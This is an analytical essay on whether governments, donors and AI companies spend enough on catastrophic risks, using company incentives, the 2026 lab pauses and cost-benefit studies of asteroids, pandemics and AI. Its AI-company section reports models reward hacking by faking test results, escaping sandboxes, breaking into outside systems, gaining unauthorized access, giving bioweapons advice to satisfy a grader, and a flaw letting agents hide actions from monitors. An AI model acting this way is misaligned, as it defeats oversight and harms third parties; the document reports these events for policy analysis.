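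Grantmakers can work faster, but that has risks. Coefficient now usually requires approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and it approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants totaling more than twice the top of its original estimate for its main 2026 round. The head of the company that runs the fund said the process caused confusion and delays, and that some applications that evaluators had recommended didn't go forward.

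Political influence may be scarcer than research money. The AI industry spent about $105 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent $310,000. Other groups also lobby for safety, and companies sometimes support regulation, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. But if researchers find a way to make AI systems safer and it is expensive to use, developers may not adopt it without a law or pressure from customers, and a larger research budget wouldn't provide either.

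## The conduct of AI companies: does safety research already have an owner?

AI companies can lose customers when their models misbehave, whereas no company loses customers when NASA misses an asteroid. AI companies may therefore pay for a good deal of safety research without help from donors or governments. If so, AI safety may already have an owner, and the small size of private donations would matter much less.

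### Why a company would pay for safety

A model that doesn't do what people ask is a poor product. Engineers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for completing them. If a task is badly designed, the model may learn to cheat, for example by faking a test result instead of fixing a faulty program. Customers won't pay much for a model that cheats, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it.

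A company that stops its models from cheating on customers' work may also protect everyone else by preventing much worse behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' computers. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. However, Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of dangerous behavior.

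Accidents are also expensive. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had to strengthen its security, which it said brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws could make them pay for harm, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

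Many employees care about safety, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left OpenAI after the two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned that May. Their reasons may have varied, but a company with a reputation for carelessness will probably find it harder to hire people like them.

### Why it might not pay enough

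As Wiener's point about liability implies, a company bears only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that does $20 trillion of harm. A safety program that cuts the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points prevents an average of $20 billion of harm, but saves the shareholders at most $1 billion. If the program costs $3 billion, it prevents almost seven times that amount in harm, yet the company would lose money on it.

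Publishing a safety method lets rivals use it for free, so the company that paid for it loses any commercial advantage. Safety work can also make a company lose its lead. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a new model for three months of testing. If both release now, each earns $4 billion. If both delay, each earns $5 billion, because fewer accidents scare customers away. But if only one delays, it earns $1 billion and its rival earns $7 billion. Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

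All of this fits into one inequality. Let B be the value of a safety project to everyone, s the share of that value that goes to the company, c the cost of the work and d what the company expects to lose from the delay. A company that cares only about profit will fund the project if:

sB > c + d

Suppose two projects would each cost an AI company 10, cause no delay and be worth 100 to the world. One stops the company's agents from deleting customers' files, and the company captures 30 of the benefit. The other tests for a rare failure that no current customer is likely to encounter, and the company captures 5. The company will fund only the first, because the second returns less to it than it costs.

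If profit drives AI companies' spending on safety, we would expect them to pay for making their models obedient and reliable and for protecting their own systems, but to neglect research on rare extreme failures, independent evaluation and shared standards. They would neglect nearly all safety work if it were just like an asteroid survey, and would pay for all of it if their employees' concern or their own fear of accidents were strong enough.

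### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing worth a large sum to research that a profit-seeking company would be expected to neglect. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. No customer had such a system yet. OpenAI also planned to share the results widely and help make other companies' models safe, so much of the benefit would have gone to others.

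Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders had also routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

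The promise was so vague that it is hard to prove OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, an even schedule would have provided 5 a year. One or two units would fall well short of that, but OpenAI could still make up the difference by mid-2027. Other teams' work could count too, because the promise covered the whole problem. None of this explains why executives kept refusing the team's requests if the problem was as urgent as OpenAI had said.

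Office politics may partly explain why the team had trouble getting computing power. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after that, though another said it had existed from the start. The team, like NASA's planetary defense office, had little standing despite its important duty, and once Sutskever was gone, nobody on it had enough influence to argue for its share.

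Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. Testing current models benefits OpenAI sooner, so the change fits the profit motive. It may also be better science, since researchers can't run experiments on systems that don't exist. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm, but he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical.

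### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In a 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

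Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
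- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A delay hurts the company less in these situations, because it is either comfortably ahead or facing rivals that also take precautions. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would hurt it most. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

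The new policy doesn't prove that Anthropic put profit first, since a company that cared only about the world's safety might also refuse to pause if a worse company would take its place. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, having raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Whatever its motive, a company that won't pause alone can't provide the restraint that everyone needs, a problem shared by other weakest-link goods.

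In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the government had become less interested in regulation. A single company may also be unable to implement some security measures. The research organization RAND considers it "currently not possible" to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model if they make it a top priority. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it hasn't promised to.

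Anthropic's conduct also provides some evidence against the profit explanation. In May 2025 it activated safeguards meant to keep people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the benefit goes to the public, and such an attack would be a rare, extreme failure, so a company guided by profit would be expected to neglect the risk. Some other companies adopted similar filters. Anthropic said the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so companies may well protect the public from catastrophe when the cost is low enough. The February change concerned measures that could cost far more.

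### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026, and part of the slowdown came before that summer's accidents. The dates below come from Anthropic's August post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| When | Company | What it stopped or gave up | For how long |
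|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training progress on a model that had begun to cheat | Three days' worth |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| From April | Anthropic | Most new product features | Most teams finished by early summer |
| July and August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
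| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until October 1 |

During the April effort, about three months before the July accidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It was worried that well-resourced attackers would try to steal its new Mythos model and that its own agents were becoming difficult to monitor. This gave it a strong business reason to act, and it did so without a public scandal. The move is good evidence that companies will devote staff to protecting what belongs to them.

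The effort left a gap that affected other people. Anthropic wrote that it had missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms run. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after an outside firm mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of the records after each evaluation. It may have overlooked the danger, but a company looking after its own interests would also be likely to secure its own computers first.

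In response, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, such as programs that can run code. It estimated that the monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Three years earlier it had promised 20 percent of its secured computing to long-term safety, and reportedly delivered far less. These are shares of different totals, so the two amounts can't be compared directly. Still, OpenAI committed a large, continuing amount of computing to controlling the agents it already had, while executives refused extra computing for research on controlling future ones.

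Training resumed on October 1 with stronger barriers in place. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes keeping training offline and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws.

The work also helped outsiders. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and OpenAI reported it to Brotli's developers, who released a corrected version. OpenAI provided this benefit for free, but it had found the flaw while protecting itself, and reporting it took little effort.

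### Asking for rules and auditors

A company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone may still want everyone to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter, the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

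The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies care about safety and don't expect competition to provide enough of it, but weak evidence that their employers will pay for it. Signing required little sacrifice, and the letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself. Established companies might also gain from rules that make it harder for new ones to compete. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for such rules.

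On September 29, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on independent evaluation and shared standards. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of the board oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't name any auditors, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

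At a December 3 meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they hire demanding auditors and publish the results, the simple profit explanation will look weaker. But they made these promises while facing an investigation and possible new liability. Greater liability raises s, the company's share of the benefit from preventing harm, so even a selfish company would fund more safety work.

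The accord doesn't settle how independent the auditors must be. Under Anthropic's stricter policy, the experts who review its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on business from companies like it. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also noted that no well-established organizations did this kind of review, as one would expect if nobody had much reason to pay for them.

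Companies have let some outsiders examine their systems anyway. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this by late October. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the review. Still, Redwood is one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees, so donors help keep such reviewers operating.

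### Will the spending last?

The spending that followed the July accidents has two plausible explanations. Companies may have learned how much an accident can cost them, and if so, they will probably keep spending for as long as their models could cause another. Or they may be going through the cycle of alarm and neglect, and the effort will probably fade as reporters and officials lose interest. Only five months had passed by early December, which is too soon to tell, since New Orleans residents took about two years to lose interest in their levees.

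Even a fall in spending would be hard to interpret. Suppose OpenAI monitors all of its risky training in 2026 at a cost of 20 percent, and the cost falls to 5 percent by 2028. The company may have found a cheaper way to monitor everything, or it may have become careless and now monitor only a quarter of the training. The useful measure is therefore the share of risky work a company monitors.

Without a breakdown of AI companies' safety spending, outsiders can't yet measure directly how much goes to rare extreme failures and how much to problems that customers already complain about. Nearly everything known about the 2026 pauses comes from the two companies that paused, and they chose what to disclose. Much less is known about Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

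## Cost-benefit studies: is too little being spent?

Whether governments, donors and companies spend too little depends on what more money would achieve, so even a complete record of their spending would not be enough to tell. Suppose a program costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It prevents an average of $100 million in losses a year, so it is worth funding. In general, a program passes a cost-benefit test if the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost.

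Most of the loss in a catastrophe would be deaths, so economists need to put a value on preventing a death. They usually infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Posner estimated that an average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, according to Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space*. If 100,000 people each pay $70, they spend $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life, though it isn't a sum anyone would accept in exchange for dying.

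### Posner's inverse method

Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic bioterror attack is, so Richard Posner calculated what yearly probability would justify the money already being spent to prevent one. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* gives his figures from a 2005 talk. He valued the loss of 100 million American lives at $700 trillion, or $7 million each, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on prevention, and dividing that by $1 quadrillion gives a probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true yearly probability was much higher, so he concluded that the government was spending too little.

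This division treats the $2 billion as the price of removing the whole risk, so Posner's method gives the same answer no matter how much extra money would reduce the risk. A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know that amount. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the average loss is $100 billion a year. Suppose Congress adds $200 million to the budget. The increase is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 1 percent, which prevents $1 billion in losses, but not if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percent, which prevents only $100 million.

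Parson worked out when the method would give the right budget. Let E be yearly spending, L the loss, and P the probability that remains at that level of spending. Suppose 1 percent more spending always cuts P by a percent. The extra spending costs E/100 and prevents losses of aPL/100. The best budget is the one at which these are equal:

E/L = aP

Posner's ratio therefore equals the probability only if a is 1, meaning that 1 percent more money always buys 1 percent less risk. With a probability of 1 in 10,000, the $2 billion budget would already be right if a were 0.02. Parson acknowledged that Posner used the method only for rough comparisons between widely different numbers. But even a fiftyfold gap can't show that more spending is worthwhile if the spending barely reduces the risk.

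Reason's writer also objected that Posner counted only direct spending on biodefense, when intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical research also reduce the danger. The writer guessed that total spending implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That range is too high to be plausible, because it would require spending $100 billion to $1 trillion a year against bioterrorism. The objection still holds, because leaving out useful spending makes a hazard look more neglected than it is.

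### Asteroids: what is left to find

Posner also applied his method to an asteroid 2 kilometers across that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, averaged over rich and poor countries, the loss would be $3 quadrillion. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search, which implies a probability of 1 in 750 million. Parson put the actual probability at about 1 in 250,000, or 3,000 times higher.

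For a 10-kilometer asteroid that would kill everyone, Posner cut the value of a life to $50,000, arguing that people largely ignore risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for this persuasive. Strangely, the lower value also put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a fifth of the cost of losing a quarter of the population, even after Posner doubled the deaths to account for people who would never be born. A normal value would have strengthened Posner's conclusion that the asteroid search deserved more money.

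Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids, which makes the next survey less valuable. In 2002, NASA asked a team of specialists to compare the costs and benefits of looking for smaller ones. Their report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), became the basis for Congress's later orders. Universe Today reported the price as $236 million for a twenty-year search or $397 million for a seven-year one.

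A second team repeated the exercise with better models of the damage. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated the risk that undiscovered objects would still pose in 2023 if existing searches continued. It averaged 180 deaths and injuries a year worldwide, worth about $757 million including property damage. The figures that Reason quoted in 2005 put each person's yearly risk of dying in a large impact at 1 in 2 million, or more than 3,000 deaths a year, but they covered all large asteroids, whether discovered or not. Better models may account for some of the difference, but much of it comes from finding large asteroids and establishing that they will miss Earth.

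A survey that found 90 percent of objects larger than 140 meters would cut the 180 casualties to fewer than 80, at a cost of $750 million to $2 billion. Stokes and colleagues concluded that the benefits were well above the costs. Their figures imply a benefit of at least $420 million a year. If that benefit begins after ten years, continues indefinitely and is discounted at 4 percent a year, it is worth about $7 billion today. NEO Surveyor costs $1.6 billion, so it would still pay for itself if the benefit were only $95 million a year.

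An asteroid survey prevents harm only if people can deflect a dangerous object or get out of its way. If they could do so less than about a quarter of the time, the survey would not be worth its cost.

The other is that 95 percent of the remaining risk comes from large objects that could disrupt the global climate. If existing telescopes would find all of those, the rest of the risk would amount to about $38 million a year. Removing 90 percent of it would be worth less than $600 million today, which is less than even the cheapest survey would cost. The case for the 140-meter survey therefore depends heavily on its also finding the last few large asteroids.

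The calculation is also much less favorable for the United States alone. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so they might account for four of the hundred casualties avoided each year. US agencies today typically use a figure of $10 million per casualty, which gives $40 million a year plus some property, probably less than the $95 million needed. The country may well resemble A in the earlier example, for which the asteroid survey cost 100 but was worth only 90. If so, Congress's reluctance to pay was partly national self-interest and not only a failure of domestic politics.

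### Pandemics: building vaccine factories early

Vaccinating the world against COVID-19 was delayed mostly because companies needed time to expand production after regulators approved the vaccines. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated the value of building the factories in advance. The program would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. The world could then vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited until the next pandemic to build them.

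They estimated the benefit as follows:

1. They used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often small and large ones occur relative to each other, and data from the last twenty years to estimate how often epidemics arrive now. A pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 comes about once in 105 years.
2. They valued deaths at $1.3 million each, a worldwide average, and added lost economic output and lost schooling. Pandemics of all sizes cost an average of $712 billion a year, of which deaths account for 73 percent.
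3. They assumed that vaccines could prevent half of the harm, with the other half avoided by other means or not avoidable by vaccines.
4. They compared the program with a vaccination campaign in which governments still acted quickly but had no spare factories.

The program brings extra benefits of $539 billion and extra costs of $35 billion, a net gain of $504 billion. These figures cover only the next serious pandemic and are discounted by 4 percent a year.

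Glennerster and colleagues also looked at smaller and larger programs, which helps show the benefit of additional spending. Spending $30 billion upfront gains $303 billion. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion, and a further $53 billion adds another $201 billion. The return per dollar falls, but even the last $53 billion produces gains several times as large.

They then changed one assumption at a time and looked for the point at which the program would no longer be worthwhile.

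| Assumption | Baseline | Net gain with a pessimistic value | Value at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of pandemics | One like COVID-19 every 105 years | $293 billion if half as frequent | One-twentieth as frequent |
| Share of harm that vaccines prevent | 50% | $288 billion at 30% | 3% |
| Factory capacity devoted to vaccines that succeed | 30% | $425 billion at 20% | 1.2% |
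| Yearly discount rate | 4% | $328 billion at 6% | 114% |

If all four pessimistic values in the table were true at once, and their effects multiplied together, the gain would still be about $90 billion.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the owners could recover 70 percent of the yearly cost by renting out the factories between pandemics. The program would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year beyond normal demand, and it is hard to see who would rent so much of it. But even with no rental income, the program's extra cost would rise only to about $140 billion, leaving a gain of about $400 billion.

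Companies have little reason to build these factories. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments have a much stronger reason. The United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a program that protected only its own population, and Brazil would gain $15 billion. Free riding is a poor explanation for why no country builds early. A country that does leaves more supplies for others when the pandemic comes, which gives them less reason to build their own factories, but the United States would gain its $61 billion even if no other country built early.

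### AI: Jones's estimate

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The country gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response. Many experts think AI could be at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

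The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore added assumptions about how well spending works. In his baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and money can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated. The model counts only the interests of people alive today. It gives these results:

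| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | nothing |
| Money can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly those with a low risk or ineffective spending. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. For example, he drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, and a range of 0 to 0.2 percent would have produced zero far more often.

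The results are hard to reconcile with the basic calculation. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8 percent of that for ten years would cost about $88,000. In return, the risk of death would fall from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the baseline program would cost more than twice as much as it is worth.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending over a ten-year period, which makes the benefit look ten times larger relative to the cost. If so, each result applies to a risk ten times as high as the one stated. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would be optimal for a 10 percent risk, and spending nothing would be optimal for a 1 percent risk. Under his other baseline assumptions, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4 percent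 to justify any spending, or about 0.8 percent if the analysis also counted one future generation.

Some experts do put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But no survey can establish how much the spending would reduce the risk, and actual budgets are so small that the effect of the first few billion dollars matters far more than the effect of spending a year's GDP.

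If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the total is $3.4 quadrillion. A 1 percent risk of everyone dying is then an average loss of $34 trillion, so another $1 billion of safety research is worthwhile if it eliminates at least 1/34,000 of the risk. Jones's baseline implies that it would eliminate only about 1/84,000. But that figure is a guess, and it implies that the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth billion. If early research finds the easiest ways to make AI systems safer, the first billion could easily do several times better than Jones assumed. It could also do worse if the field lacks people who can use the money or if companies ignore the results.

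### Counting only people alive now

Some advocates of preventing catastrophes base their case mainly on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. This is a form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a major priority. Suppose 100 trillion people could live if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average, worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. By this reasoning, almost any sacrifice to reduce the risk would be justified.

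In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say a democratic government can't base policy on an argument that demands so much of people alive today. They add that it doesn't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. If a program cuts the chance that all 340 million Americans will die by one in a million, it saves 340 lives on average, which is worth $3.4 billion at $10 million per life.

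The study by Glennerster and colleagues supports Shulman and Thornley's claim for pandemics, since its main result counts future generations only as the people who will face the next pandemic. For AI, leaving out future generations makes a real difference to Jones's corrected figures. Shulman and Thornley could still be right, but their argument needs evidence that a particular program would deliver the one-in-a-million reduction.

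### Several catastrophes at once

These studies all examine one danger at a time, but Martin and Pindyck found that programs can each be worth funding alone without all being worth funding together. Suppose a country faces five dangers. It would give up 20 percent of its income to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 12 percent of its income, or 60 percent for all five. If a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income, as in Jones's model, the country should pay for three programs and accept the other two dangers.

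Whether Martin and Pindyck's result matters depends on the size of the programs. NEO Surveyor's total cost is less than 0.01 percent of one year's American GDP, and the vaccine program's initial cost is less than 0.1 percent of the world's. Neither would leave a country noticeably poorer, so governments can reasonably judge them separately. A program that took 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would affect what else a country could afford, so the result would apply fully.

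### When the numbers are guesses

Parson agreed with Posner that each of the dangers in the book deserved more effort, but thought Posner's general method failed. Posner had promised one framework for all the dangers but kept abandoning it for arguments specific to each. Parson considered this sensible because the dangers require such different responses. For asteroids, the choice is mostly about how to spend public money well. Reducing bioterrorism may require more police powers and limits on research, and Parson didn't think anyone could settle a conflict between security and liberty by adding up what people would pay. Limits on AI development could raise a similar problem, since a cost-benefit study is less useful for deciding who may build powerful AI systems than for deciding how much safety research a government should fund.

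Analysts can also get whatever answer they want by making up probabilities. Posner considered a physics experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that might, in theory, destroy the Earth. He put the experiment's net benefit at $400 million before counting that risk. If the yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 10 million, the risk cost $500 million and the experiment wasn't worth running. But a European team had put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million, which cuts the cost of the risk to $10 million and makes the experiment worthwhile. Neither probability was based on observed disasters, since there had never been one.

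A rough probability is sometimes enough for a decision, as with the tsunami warning system. Glennerster and colleagues based their estimate on centuries of epidemics, and the vaccine program would be worthwhile even if that estimate were up to twenty times too high. A rough probability is much less helpful for AI, where reasonable people disagree by more than a factor of ten.

The money could also do more good elsewhere. If better roads would save a life for every $1 million, then $1 billion spent on AI safety should have to save 1,000 lives on average, rather than the 100 that would be enough if each life is valued at $10 million. With a 1 percent risk, the spending would have to eliminate one part in 3,400 of that risk. Glennerster and colleagues tested a milder version of this objection by assuming that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30, which reduced their net gain by only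 $10 billion.

### How much rests on one assumption

The claim that governments spend too little on pandemics is the most robust of these, at least for vaccine factories. It would still hold if there were large errors in every major input, and it holds for the United States acting alone. It doesn't imply that every item in the government's July 2026 estimate is worth buying. A larger stockpile of anthrax drugs, for example, would need its own study.

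NASA was clearly spending too little on asteroids in 2004, when it had $4 million a year and hundreds of large objects left to find. The case for NEO Surveyor is good when benefits to the whole world are counted, but it depends on the survey finding the remaining large asteroids and on people being able to act on the warning. A further survey for even smaller asteroids would be harder to justify, because each successful search leaves less risk for the next one to remove.

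Posner's claim about bioterrorism rests on the unproven assumption that extra spending would cut the risk appreciably. The case for spending more on AI safety research rests on the same assumption. If the risk is at least 1 percent, the next billion dollars would only have to reduce it slightly to be worthwhile, but nobody has yet measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces the risk.
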